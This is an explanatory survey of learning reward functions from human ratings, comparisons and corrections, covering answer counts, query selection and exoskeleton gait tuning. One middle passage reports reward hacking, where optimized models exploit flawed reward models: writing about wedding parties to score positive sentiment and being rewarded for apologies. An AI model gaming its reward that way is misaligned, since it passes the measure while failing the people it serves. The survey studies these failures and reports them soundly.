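A ranking shows which motion is best but not whether any of them is good. Ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" can show this, and people can give them after watching one motion at a time. But people use rating scales differently. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one person rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another rates them 7, 8 and 9, although both put the films in the same order.

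Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, keep the order and ignore the size of the gaps. Their method, R4, repeatedly takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted reward and compares their ranks with the person's ratings. For n classes, the loss is

(1/n) · Σᵢ (predicted rankᵢ − ratingᵢ)².

Suppose the person rates R as bad (0), H as neutral (1) and M as good (2). A robot with weights of (0, −2) scores them at −2, −2.4 and −1, so it puts H at rank 0, R at 1 and M at 2. The loss is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The true weights rank all three correctly, so their loss is zero. Ordinary ranks change in whole-number jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training, which is why R4 replaces them with a smooth approximation.

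If the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the true reward, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that agree with every rating. An earlier method of learning from ratings also pushed all the motions in a class toward the same score, which can rule out the true reward, whereas R4 lets their scores differ.

Kharyal and colleagues first tested R4 with simulated ratings. On three robot tasks with a fixed set of rated motions, it led to faster learning or better final behavior than the earlier rating method. They then compared R4 with that method and three pairwise methods on six tasks where answers arrived during training. R4 learned significantly faster than the others on three tasks and reached higher final rewards on four. Each method received the same number of answers, but each pairwise answer involved assessing two motions instead of one. R4 also had its own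 schedule for requesting ratings and way of choosing motions. The other methods used their default settings, after tests showed that R4's schedule made them worse.

Eight people then gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two simulated tasks. They chose how many classes to use, from 4 to 12, and sometimes put only one motion in a class. R4 still learned significantly faster than the earlier rating method and reached higher rewards on both tasks. Participants rated their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). But they never compared or ranked motions, so the study can't show whether ratings are easier or more informative than the alternatives.

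*Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), a study of other rating tasks, had participants judge items in several ways and then choose which of the resulting orders best matched their preferences. They clearly favored the order based on their pairwise answers over those based on stars or numerical estimates, although comparing every pair took longer.

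## Why preference questions multiply in large action spaces

Comparing two clips takes a person a few seconds, but learning from comparisons can be slow for four reasons when a machine has many possible behaviors. People may have to give many answers. They also make mistakes, so it can take several answers to establish what one reliable answer would. The machine may take a long time to choose the next pair. Finally, the learned reward may be wrong about behaviors unlike any that people have judged, and fixing it takes more questions.

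### Counting the answers

Suppose a robot picks one of four moves at each of 20 steps. It has 4²⁰ possible trajectories, or about 1.1 trillion. Suppose also that people never make mistakes and that knowing one trajectory's reward gives no clue about any other's.

Identifying the best trajectory with certainty requires every other trajectory to lose at least one comparison, because one that has never lost might be the best. Each comparison produces one loser, so finding the best of N trajectories takes at least N − 1 comparisons. With 1.1 trillion trajectories, a person taking three seconds per answer would need more than 100,000 years.

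Forty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of the 4²⁰ trajectories, because 4²⁰ equals 2⁴⁰. But when the trajectories' rewards are unrelated, each comparison rules out only one candidate for the best trajectory, while an ideal question would rule out half of the remaining candidates.

The count changes completely if the reward is linear in three features. Each comparison then cuts the space of possible weights along a plane through the origin, and all the possible comparisons together divide it into regions. All the weights within a region put the trajectories in the same order, so the number of regions is also the number of possible orders. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, used this kind of argument to find the fewest answers that could ever be enough. For the robot, it goes as follows:

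1. N trajectories form about N²/2 pairs. With N = 2⁴⁰, that makes 2⁷⁹ planes.
2. When m planes are already in place, they cross a new plane in m lines through the origin, which divide it into 2m wedges. Each wedge splits one region in two, so the new plane adds 2m regions.
3. Adding these up over all 2⁷⁹ planes gives about (2⁷⁹)², or 2¹⁵⁸, regions.

Some planes cross along the same line, because preferring H to M and M to R implies preferring H to R, but this hardly changes the total. Each answer can at best halve the number of remaining orders, so learning the whole order takes at least 158 answers. If the rewards are unrelated, any of the N! orders is possible, and by the same reasoning learning the order takes at least about 42 trillion answers.

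If the robot made 40 moves instead of 20, it would have about 1.2 × 10²⁴ trajectories. Finding the best one would take about that many answers if their rewards were unrelated, while the minimum for the linear reward would only double, to about 318.

### When questions come close to the minimum

To reach that minimum, each question must split the remaining orders about evenly. Binary search does this when only one number is unknown, such as the ideal height for the mug. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an eye doctor who finds a good prescription among millions by asking a few times whether a lens is better or worse.

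For harder cases, they place n objects at known positions in a d-dimensional space and assume that a person prefers whichever object is closer to an unknown ideal point. Linear rewards fit the same framework. Their algorithm adds objects to the ranking one at a time and asks only questions that earlier answers don't settle. Once k objects are in order, the chance that a given comparison with the next object is still unsettled is only about 1/k². There are k such comparisons, so the next object requires about 1/k questions on average. Summed over all the objects, this grows like log n, and including the dependence on d makes the total of order d log n.

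This average treats every possible order as equally likely. In the worst case, the algorithm can need n − 1 answers even in two dimensions, because a region can have n − 1 sides and the algorithm has to check each one. Random questions are inefficient even in ordinary cases. In two dimensions, asking about a random half of all pairs would settle the order at most a quarter of the time.

### What mistakes add

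In the mug example, a person with β = 1 prefers H to R with probability 0.832. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, an answer that is right with probability p carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, or about 0.35 here. At that rate, 158 bits take at least 450 answers.

Many questions are harder than this one. If two rewards differ by 0.1, the better motion wins only 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 550 answers to collect one bit of information. A trillion trajectories would include many near ties, so learning their exact order is infeasible. It is also unnecessary, since theorists usually ask only for behavior within some tolerance ε of the best. Distinguishing a win rate of 50% from one of 50% + δ takes on the order of 1/δ² answers, which is why 1/ε² appears in many of their results.

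Repeating a question helps only if the person's mistakes are independent. Someone who misjudges how close the mug is to the laptop may give the same wrong answer every time. For such persistent errors, the number of answers in Jamieson and Nowak's guarantee rises to order d log² n, and the resulting ranking is only approximately correct.

Easy questions have a different drawback. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when the reward gap between two motions grows from 0 to 1, the better one's chance of winning rises from 50% to 73%. When the gap grows from 8 to 9, the chance rises only from 99.97% to 99.99%, and detecting that change would take many thousands of answers. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, find that nearly even pairs are therefore best for measuring how far apart rewards are. Their upper bound on the number of answers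 needed grows with 1/V², where V is p(1 − p) for the most lopsided question and p is the better motion's chance of winning. Moving that question from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 raises the bound more than 600-fold. They suggest that this may be a weakness of the model, since clear preferences would be expected to be more informative.

### Finding the next question

A person may take three seconds to say which of two motions they prefer, then wait much longer for the robot to choose the next pair. Suppose six parameters describe a robot's motion, such as its speed and height, and each has ten possible settings. That gives a million motions and about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. At one microsecond per pair, checking them all would take the robot almost six days for each question. A seventh parameter would multiply the number of pairs by about 100.

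Methods with guarantees often search an even larger space. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, point out that several earlier algorithms search the entire space of policies. With four actions in each of 200 states, there are about 10¹²⁰ policies.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also say that choosing pairs accounts for most of their algorithm's computation. The algorithm picks the two policies whose features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have covered least. This choice doesn't depend on anyone's answers, so the algorithm can prepare every pair in advance and nobody has to wait, but it can't use early answers to improve later questions.

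### Behaviors that nobody has judged

Suppose every motion that the robot with the mug shows passes the laptop at the same distance. The person's answers can reveal how much they mind height, but no number of answers can reveal how much weight they give to distance from the laptop. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) states more generally that recovering the true weights is mathematically impossible when the examples don't span the feature space, and that practical data often don't span it.

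A simple reward doesn't remove the problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much the situations that the best policy would visit differ from those in the data. Even with only five features, the guarantee becomes meaningless when this mismatch is 10,000. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, when coverage is good, order 1/ε answers can be enough to learn from a fixed dataset, instead of the usual 1/ε².

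Gaps in coverage matter because optimization favors options that the reward model overrates, and the overrating grows with the number of options. Suppose all the options are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring option out of 16 is overrated by about 1.8, and the top-scoring option out of 1.1 trillion by about 7. Real errors aren't independent, but the overrating still tends to grow with the number of options.

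*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard on a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored especially well, so the language model learned to steer its text toward a wedding party whatever the prompt. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes such failures to a change in the data, because stronger optimization leads the policy to produce different responses from the ones people judged.

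*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows how this happens during training. The reward came from written criteria for answers to medical questions, and the researchers tracked a separate, more trusted score on a harder test. Both scores rose at first, but the trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. Earlier work had found the same pattern with reward models learned from preferences. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a reward model that judges robots from images, which failed on the subset of behavior that optimization made more common.

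New comparisons can correct these errors, but they require asking people more questions. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the divergence, but each round helps less than the last.

A reward model can also underrate good behavior. Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that a policy may abandon barely explored regions too early. Underrating is harder to notice than overrating. The machine keeps producing behavior that the model overrates, so people eventually see it, but they may never see behavior that the model underrates.

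### What the theorems guarantee

The simplest mathematical version of the problem is the dueling bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks two of K options and finds out only which one won. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as preference learning with a single state. Finding a nearly best option takes on the order of K log(1/δ)/ε² answers, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of failure. The order is the same when people name the winner of a longer list. If every trajectory counted as a separate option, K would be 1.1 trillion.

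Xu and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that trajectories pass through the same states. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backward. In each state, it runs a small dueling bandit over the available actions, following each action with the best behavior it has already found for the later steps. For S states, A actions and H steps, this takes on the order of

H²SA log(S/δ) / ε²

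comparisons, and no method can do better than order SA/ε². These were the first bounds for general preference-based reinforcement learning that hold after a finite number of comparisons.

The bound no longer depends on the number of trajectories, but it is still large. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is about 265 million comparisons and the lower limit is 80,000 for a problem with 200 states, four actions, 20 steps, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

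The guarantee also assumes that people favor a policy more often the better it is on average. This assumption can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but the second wins 90% of the comparisons. Preferences between three policies can also form a cycle, with each losing to the next.

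The machine usually needs far more practice than a person could judge. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) presents a method in which the number of human answers doesn't grow with the amount of practice. It places an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person, and the interface keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether those functions roughly agree on its reward relative to one fixed reference trajectory. If they do, it returns that value without asking the person. If not, the person compares the two trajectories several times, and the interface converts the win rate into a reward and drops the functions that don't fit.

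The algorithm uses on the order of d²/(α²g²) answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, where g is the reward error it can tolerate. The eluder dimension, d, measures how many times a trajectory's reward can be hard to predict from the trajectories before it, and is roughly the number of features when the reward is linear. The smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities is α.

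The method requires the true reward to be among the candidates and the curve to be known and never flat. Wang and colleagues prove that without these conditions, comparisons can fail to identify the best policy. Even if the curve is never flat, its minimum slope, α, can be tiny. If the robot can earn up to 1 at each of 20 steps, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 20. At that difference, the Bradley–Terry curve has a slope of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the factor 1/α² is more than 10¹⁷.

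Zhan and colleagues obtain a bound with similar strengths and weaknesses. For a reward that is linear in d known features, their bound on the number of human answers grows with d²/ε² but not with the number of states or actions. However, it also grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

These results are about finding good behavior. Drago and colleagues instead want a reward that is accurate for every state and action, so that it remains useful in new circumstances. With ten states, four actions and 20 steps, there are 40 combinations of state and action at each step, and about 10³² trajectories. If each trajectory could have any value at all, every one would have to appear in a question. If the values are sums of rewards at each step, and people never make mistakes, the minimum is

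HSA(SA − 1)/2 = 15,600

questions when the machine fixes them in advance. When it can use earlier answers, the minimum falls to order HSA log₂(SA), or about 4,300.

Drago and colleagues prove that leaving even one question out of a minimal set can produce the largest possible error in the learned reward. Suppose the missing question is whether H is better than M. The other answers may fit a reward that gives everything to H and nothing to M just as well as they fit the reverse. If the machine learns the wrong one, it loses the whole difference in reward, however large. This is a worst case, and the mistake is harmless if the machine never has to choose between H and M.

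### Every possible response as an action space

For a language model, the action space is the set of all possible responses. A model that writes 100 word pieces, choosing each from 50,000 options, has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, treat each response as a separate option. They show that some existing methods can waste an enormous number of comparisons even with only three responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. These methods produce the two poor responses more often because estimates of how they compare with the good one are uncertain. The methods then compare the poor responses with each other, which gives no information about the good one.

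The method has at least a 16% chance of remaining far from optimal for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the reward range to the weight of the penalty for changing the original model. If that ratio is 20, this can last for about 240 million rounds. The paper's own method avoids the exponential growth by comparing responses from the current policy with responses from the previous one. But when the penalty is zero, its bound on total regret grows with the square of the number of responses, so the bound is useless when there are 10⁴⁷⁰ of them.

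In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the exponential scaling to lopsided comparisons. If an improving model is always compared with its original version, it is soon preferred nearly every time, even when its responses are far from the best possible. They therefore periodically replace the comparison model with a better one. The number of comparisons is of order dR⁷/ε², where R is the reward range and d is the number of dimensions needed to describe preferences. The bound also includes a factor for the number of candidate reward functions, but not one for the number of responses.

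R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R is above about 21, so the improvement matters most when one response is overwhelmingly better than another, as with questions that have a single correct answer. The practical difference was small in tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. After three rounds of training, the new method won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out requests, against 73.0% and 72.4% for two earlier methods. A preference model answered the preference questions in place of people.

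In practice, developers have needed far fewer answers than the size of the space would suggest. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning with Preference-Based Active Queries*, note that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what a method with a fixed dataset achieved with 200,000. For each request, their algorithm considered 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. A larger model simulated the human choices, so the method might need more answers from real people.

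These language models had already learned from huge amounts of text, so they rarely wrote nonsense and people didn't have to rule it out. A reward model built on a language model can also apply a person's answer to one preference question to many similar responses.

### The size of the space or the complexity of the reward

Some of these results suggest that the main obstacle is the size of the action space, and others suggest that it is the complexity of the reward. Pavlovic and colleagues provide strong evidence for the second view. They study continuous spaces, which contain infinitely many behaviors, and assume that similar states and actions have similar rewards and consequences. Under these assumptions, one comparison per round is enough for the average regret to approach zero, so a large space does not by itself prevent learning.

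How quickly regret falls depends on how smooth the reward is and how many dimensions describe a state and an action. For a common choice of smoothness, the paper's bound implies that halving the average regret takes about 33 times as many rounds in two dimensions and about a billion times as many in ten. Fewer rounds may be enough, because this is only an upper bound.

The complexity of the reward therefore predicts the number of answers needed better than the size of the action space does, but complexity often increases with size. Longer trajectories can have a wider range of total rewards, which makes the exponential factors larger. A larger space also tends to contain more options that are almost as good as the best. In the method of Sekhari and colleagues, the machine asks only when more than one action could still be the best, and the number of questions is at most of order d²/Δ², where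 Δ is the margin by which people prefer the best action to any other. With d = 3, d²/Δ² is 100 for a margin of 0.3 and 9 million for a margin of 0.001. When the bound exceeds the number of rounds, the machine may have to ask in every round.

A larger action space also directly increases the number of candidate pairs to search and the chance that optimization will select for errors in the reward. A low feature count also doesn't include the work of finding those features.

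### Whether corrections avoid the problem

When a person corrects a robot, they search the space of trajectories for it. If they could always pick the best of the 1.1 trillion trajectories, one correction would replace more than a trillion comparisons. The robot also wouldn't need to search for an informative pair, though it would still have to plan its next motion.

In practice, a person's push usually changes the robot's planned motion only slightly, and the basic update treats the push as only one comparison between the planned and corrected motions.

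The guarantee for coactive learning depends on ‖w\*‖, the length of the true weight vector, but not explicitly on N, the number of trajectories. If rewards are unrelated, every trajectory needs its own feature, and ‖w\*‖ is √N times the typical size of a reward. The number of rounds in the guarantee grows with the square of this length, so it is proportional to N. A person who made only slight improvements might move the robot up the ranking one trajectory at a time. Learning from corrections therefore also depends on a simple reward, unless the person can jump straight to a very good motion.

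Corrections have a clearer advantage in coverage. A comparison can include only behaviors that the machine has produced, but a person can push a robot toward a motion to which it wrongly assigns a low reward. The person has to know that a better motion exists and roughly what it looks like. Someone who can't find a proof, for example, can't correct a model's failed attempt into a valid one.

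## Whether better questions or a smaller search space remove the slowness

To reduce the problems caused by a large action space, some researchers choose questions whose answers each rule out more rewards, and others shrink the space that the machine has to search. Both approaches have sped up learning, but no method addresses all four problems: the number of answers needed, the effect of mistakes, the wait for the next question, and errors about behaviors that nobody has judged.

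### Volume removal and its flaw

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose each question by volume removal, which looks for the pair of trajectories for which the person's answer should rule out the most reward weights. In a driving task, this found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't create new trajectories for them.

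"Volume" here means total probability. The robot applies Bayes' rule but doesn't rescale the results to add up to 1, so the total falls. The more it falls, the higher the question scores.

Suppose the robot with the mug thinks four sets of weights are equally likely: the three from before, (−1, −2), (−0.1, −2) and (1, −2), and a fourth, (−2, −1), for someone who minds height more than closeness to the laptop. Suppose also that people never make mistakes. Asking about R and H splits the sets evenly, because (−1, −2) and (−2, −1) favor H while the other two favor R. Either answer eliminates half the probability, so the question scores 0.5. Asking about H and M splits the sets one to three, because only (−2, −1) favors H, so it scores 0.375.

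In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues pointed out that the robot could get the highest possible score by showing the same motion twice. The person can only guess, so every set of weights gives each answer a probability of one half, and either answer removes half the total. The robot learns nothing, because all four sets lose the same share and remain equally likely.

Volume removal worked in practice because the search for the best pair rarely found this useless optimum. But the method still tended to pick motions that were hard to tell apart. To find someone's preferred speed between 0 and 10 meters per second, a robot might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

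### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question with the highest information gain:

gain = entropy(answer) − average over w of entropy(answer given w).

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term in the gain is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights they might have. The best questions are therefore ones the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot can't easily predict.

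If people never make mistakes, the second term is zero for any two motions that differ in reward. The even split between R and H then gives 1 bit, and the one-to-three split between H and M gives

−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 = 0.81 bits.

Two questions that each split the remaining candidates in half always identify one of four candidates. Asking about one candidate at a time takes 2.25 questions on average and sometimes three. Asking the person to choose between option R and an identical copy of it gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the person is as unsure of the answer as the robot is.

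With β = 1, when people do make mistakes, the two measures disagree about which question is best:

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| R or H | 0.485 | 0.43 bits |
| H or M | 0.467 | 0.23 bits |
| R or R | 0.500 | 0 bits |

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the robot picks one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that if the robot picks each question from a finite list, it can gather 95% as much information as the best sequence would by asking about three times as many questions.

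Both measures were tested in four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 randomly chosen rewards. The robot learned faster with information gain in all four, and the simulated people made fewer mistakes, particularly on the early questions. To save time, the robot chose each question from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance.

Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the final behavior learned from those answers. The study compared only these two methods, so it doesn't show how much either improves on random questions.

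The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking. The designer sets a minimum gain for each question, based on demands such as the person's time, and the robot stops when no question meets its minimum. If the minimum were 0.3 bits, the robot with the mug would ask about R and H but not about H and M. *APReL* (2021), a software library for choosing preference questions, includes a different measure, based on regret, for people who want the best behavior and don't need an accurate reward.

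Choosing questions by information gain reduces both the number of answers needed and the number of mistakes, if the model of human choice is roughly right. But each comparison conveys at most one bit, so ordering 4²⁰ trajectories under a three-feature reward still takes at least 158 answers, however good the questions are.

### Asking several questions at once

Choosing questions by information gain doesn't shorten the wait between them. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) note in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that participants in the study by Palan and colleagues raised concerns about the system's speed.

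*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) introduced a way to choose several questions together. The robot then updates its beliefs once per batch instead of after every answer, and several people with similar preferences can answer at the same time. But the robot can't just fill a batch with the highest-scoring questions, because they may all be nearly the same.

*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) addresses this with a mathematical tool that favors sets of items that are both good and different from one another. In a common form, the score of two questions with individual scores q₁ and q₂ is

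q₁²q₂²(1 − s²),

where s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two questions that each score 1 but have a similarity of 0.9 get a joint score of 0.19. Replacing one of them with a question that scores only 0.8 but has a similarity of 0.2 raises the joint score to 0.61.

Batches shorten the wait but usually increase the number of answers needed, since later questions in a batch can't be based on the answers to earlier ones. The 2019 paper proves that its method, given k ln(1/δ) times as many questions as the best one-at-a-time strategy, removes at least a fraction 1 − δ of the volume that strategy would, where k is the batch size. For batches of ten and a target of 95%, that is 30 times as many questions. The actual increase is probably much smaller, because the proof relies only on the first question in each batch.

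### Keeping a wrong answer from ruling out the truth

People sometimes answer even easy questions wrongly. If a method permanently discards every candidate reward that conflicts with an answer, one wrong answer eliminates the true reward. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prevent this in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* by judging candidate rewards on a batch of answers together.

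Each candidate reward gets one vote for every answer it agrees with. Xie and colleagues set a fraction γ, the largest share of wrong answers they expect in a batch of N, and keep any candidate that disagrees with at most γN answers, rounded up. With ten answers and γ = 0.2, a candidate needs at least eight votes, so the true reward remains a candidate even if two answers are wrong.

The cautious cut also keeps more of the wrong candidates. A candidate that agrees with each answer only by chance would pass the strict cut about once in 1,000 batches and the cautious cut about once in 18, so the robot needs more answers to narrow down the candidates. Even γ = 0.2 may not be cautious enough. If the person answers wrongly 17% of the time, as with R and H when β = 1, about 23% of batches will contain more than the two mistakes it allows.

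Xie and colleagues tested the method on tasks that included walking and handling objects with a robot hand. The method did at least as well as leading methods when the answers contained no errors, and much better when many were wrong. It also works with neural networks, unlike earlier cutting methods, which required linear rewards.

If people answer without error, the number of answers the robot needs has a proven upper limit, which grows with the complexity of the reward model, not with the number of trajectories. With that many answers, the learned reward will usually predict people's answers to questions like those already asked, but the proof does not cover behaviors unlike any that people have judged.

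### Tracking the uncertainty of a neural network

To compute information gain, the robot needs a sample of the reward functions that might be correct. Drawing that sample is easy when the reward has a few weights but hard when it is a neural network. A network with 5,000 parameters would need a table of 25 million numbers to record how uncertain each parameter is and how the uncertainties are related.

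A common shortcut is to train an ensemble of several networks and ask about the pairs on which they disagree most. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead keep one network and track its uncertainty in only 200 directions, which takes a table of 40,000 numbers. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network briefly on eight answered pairs and save 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way.
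2. Find the 200 main directions in which the snapshots vary. From then on, the network can change only along these directions.
3. Draw 100 plausible networks from the current beliefs, and use them to find the pair with the highest information gain among 150,000 candidates.
4. Update the beliefs using the person's answer, then return to step 3.

The update uses an extended Kalman filter, which engineers have long used to track things like a robot's position from noisy measurements. Like an ordinary training step, it changes the parameters in proportion to the prediction error, but it makes larger changes in directions where their values are still uncertain. The filter needs only the latest answer for each update, while the methods that Zhou and Biyik compared it with retrained on every answer so far.

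The test covered 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each after the first eight. A program answered the questions and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. The method took about 12 minutes, roughly a fifth as long as an ensemble, and predicted new answers significantly better than the ensemble.

The new method needed fewer answers mainly because it learned more from each one. Choosing the questions contributed little. The score for how quickly its predictions improved was only 0.01 higher than with random questions, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The ensemble gained 0.12 from choosing its questions (p < 0.001).

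Zhou and Biyik also tried the methods on answers collected from many people online. None of the methods predicted these answers well, and choosing the questions didn't improve any of them, probably because the people disagreed with one another. On the 12 control tasks, policies trained on each method's rewards performed similarly, so better predictions didn't lead to better behavior.

### Finding a comfortable way to walk

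The methods so far do not shrink the space of behaviors, but research on exoskeletons has. Atalante is a frame with 12 powered joints that walks for people who have lost the use of their legs. Its designers can compute gaits that keep the wearer upright, but they have no formula for comfort. They can't infer comfort from the wearer's energy use either, because the machine does the walking.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, therefore asked users to compare gaits from a library computed in advance. Their algorithm, CoSpar, combines comparisons with the suggested improvements of coactive learning. It repeats four steps:

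1. The algorithm estimates how comfortable each gait is and how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that similar gaits are similarly comfortable, so an answer about one gait also changes the estimates for its neighbors.
2. It randomly draws one comfort function that is plausible given the answers so far, and the exoskeleton walks with the gait that this function scores highest. Early draws vary widely, so the user tries many different gaits. Later draws concentrate on the promising ones.
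3. The user says whether this gait was better or worse than the previous one, or gives no preference.
4. The user can suggest a change, such as a longer step. The algorithm records the changed gait as better than the current one.

Comparing each gait with the one before it can provide 19 comparisons from 20 trials, whereas separate pairs would provide only ten. A suggestion from the user adds evidence without another trial, but it is less certain because the user hasn't yet walked with the suggested gait, so the algorithm can give it less weight.

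In simulations with 100 artificial comfort functions of two parameters, suggestions improved the results in every version of the algorithm. The version that compared separate pairs did worst.

Three able-bodied people then looked for their preferred step length among 15 options from 8 to 18 cm. After five trials, the algorithm had narrowed the search to a fairly small range. After 20, each person tried the step lengths that the algorithm had scored highest and lowest, and one in between, without knowing the scores. All three ranked them in the order the algorithm predicted. One of them also tested two pairs of parameters, step length with duration and step length with width, and the rankings matched again. These results are encouraging, but only one person tested pairs of parameters.

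### Six parameters, one line at a time

CoSpar updates its estimate for every gait in the library after every trial. With ten settings for each of six parameters, the library has a million gaits, and recording how the uncertainties in their estimates are related takes a table of a trillion numbers. With four parameters, users had to wait inconveniently long between trials, and with five or more the computation was impractical.

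Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this with LineCoSpar. Before each trial, this algorithm draws a line in a random direction through the gait it currently estimates to be best. Moving along the line might lengthen the step, shorten its duration and tilt the pelvis at once. The algorithm then chooses as CoSpar does, but only among evenly spaced points on the line and gaits that already have feedback, and collects a comparison and perhaps a suggestion.

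With m points on the line, the algorithm searches at most m + 2(t − 1) gaits in trial t, however many parameters there are. With ten points, that is at most 68 gaits in the thirtieth trial instead of a million. Each line misses almost all the gaits, but each new line passes through the best gait found so far. This works especially well when parameters are related, for example if people who like short steps also like quick ones.

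On a standard test function with three parameters, LineCoSpar found good settings faster than CoSpar. It also worked on a six-parameter function that CoSpar couldn't handle and tolerated a moderate number of wrong answers. On 100 randomly generated six-parameter functions, it found high-scoring settings within about 20 trials when it received suggestions.

This last result is probably optimistic. The simulated suggestions were always real improvements, while a person may suggest a change that feels worse. The formula given for the random functions also simplifies to a linear one, so the best setting is always at the edge of the allowed range. A search for a comfortable setting in the middle could be harder.

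Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton then tested the algorithm. It adjusted their step length, duration, width and height, along with two angles of the pelvis. Each person completed 30 trials in about an hour, making up to 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. The researchers then had them compare the algorithm's best gait with four random ones, without telling them that the search was over. Four people preferred the algorithm's gait every time, one preferred it three times and one preferred it once, for a total of 20 out of 24 comparisons.

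This shows that the algorithm usually found a better-than-average gait, but not that it found the best one. Even a gait better than only 84% of the others would beat four random gaits about half the time. The human trials also didn't compare LineCoSpar with another search method or test it without suggestions. None of the volunteers had paraplegia. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences, and name this as a next step.

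They also looked for a formula that could replace the questions. They fitted a standard measure of walking stability to five people's choices, used it to predict the sixth person's, and repeated this for each person. It predicted at least 62.5% of the choices for five of the people but only 12.5% for the other, who preferred a steadier gait. Relying on the formula would have given that person an uncomfortable exoskeleton.

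LineCoSpar eliminates most of the wait that comes from adding parameters. But the low number of answers is due more to the designers, who had already reduced the motion of 12 joints to six numbers. That reduction also means nobody can find a gait outside the library, however comfortable it might be.

### Learning about behavior before asking anyone

A machine can also build a smaller description of its behavior from unlabeled recordings. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* before they ask for any preferences.

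The method trains two neural networks together. The backward network, B, turns each situation into a list of at most a few hundred numbers. The forward network, F, produces another list, which represents where the machine will go if it takes a certain action and then behaves in a certain way. Multiplying the two lists predicts how often the machine will later visit a given situation. Training also produces a policy for each possible task, with the task described by a list of numbers, z.

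To teach the machine a task, people compare recorded segments σ₁ and σ₂. Under simplifying assumptions, the probability that they prefer σ₁ is

logistic(z · (B(σ₁) − B(σ₂))),

where B(σ) is the average of B over the segment. This is a linear reward with z as the weights, but the machine has learned the features instead of a designer choosing them. While B stays fixed, finding z is a simple optimization problem without misleading local solutions. The method then adjusts both networks to the particular task.

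Yang and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated tasks in four groups, with 2,000 scripted comparisons per task. The average scores, out of a possible 1,000, were:

| Tasks | Best earlier preference method | With learned representation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 847 |
| Moving a point to a corner | 338 | 571 |

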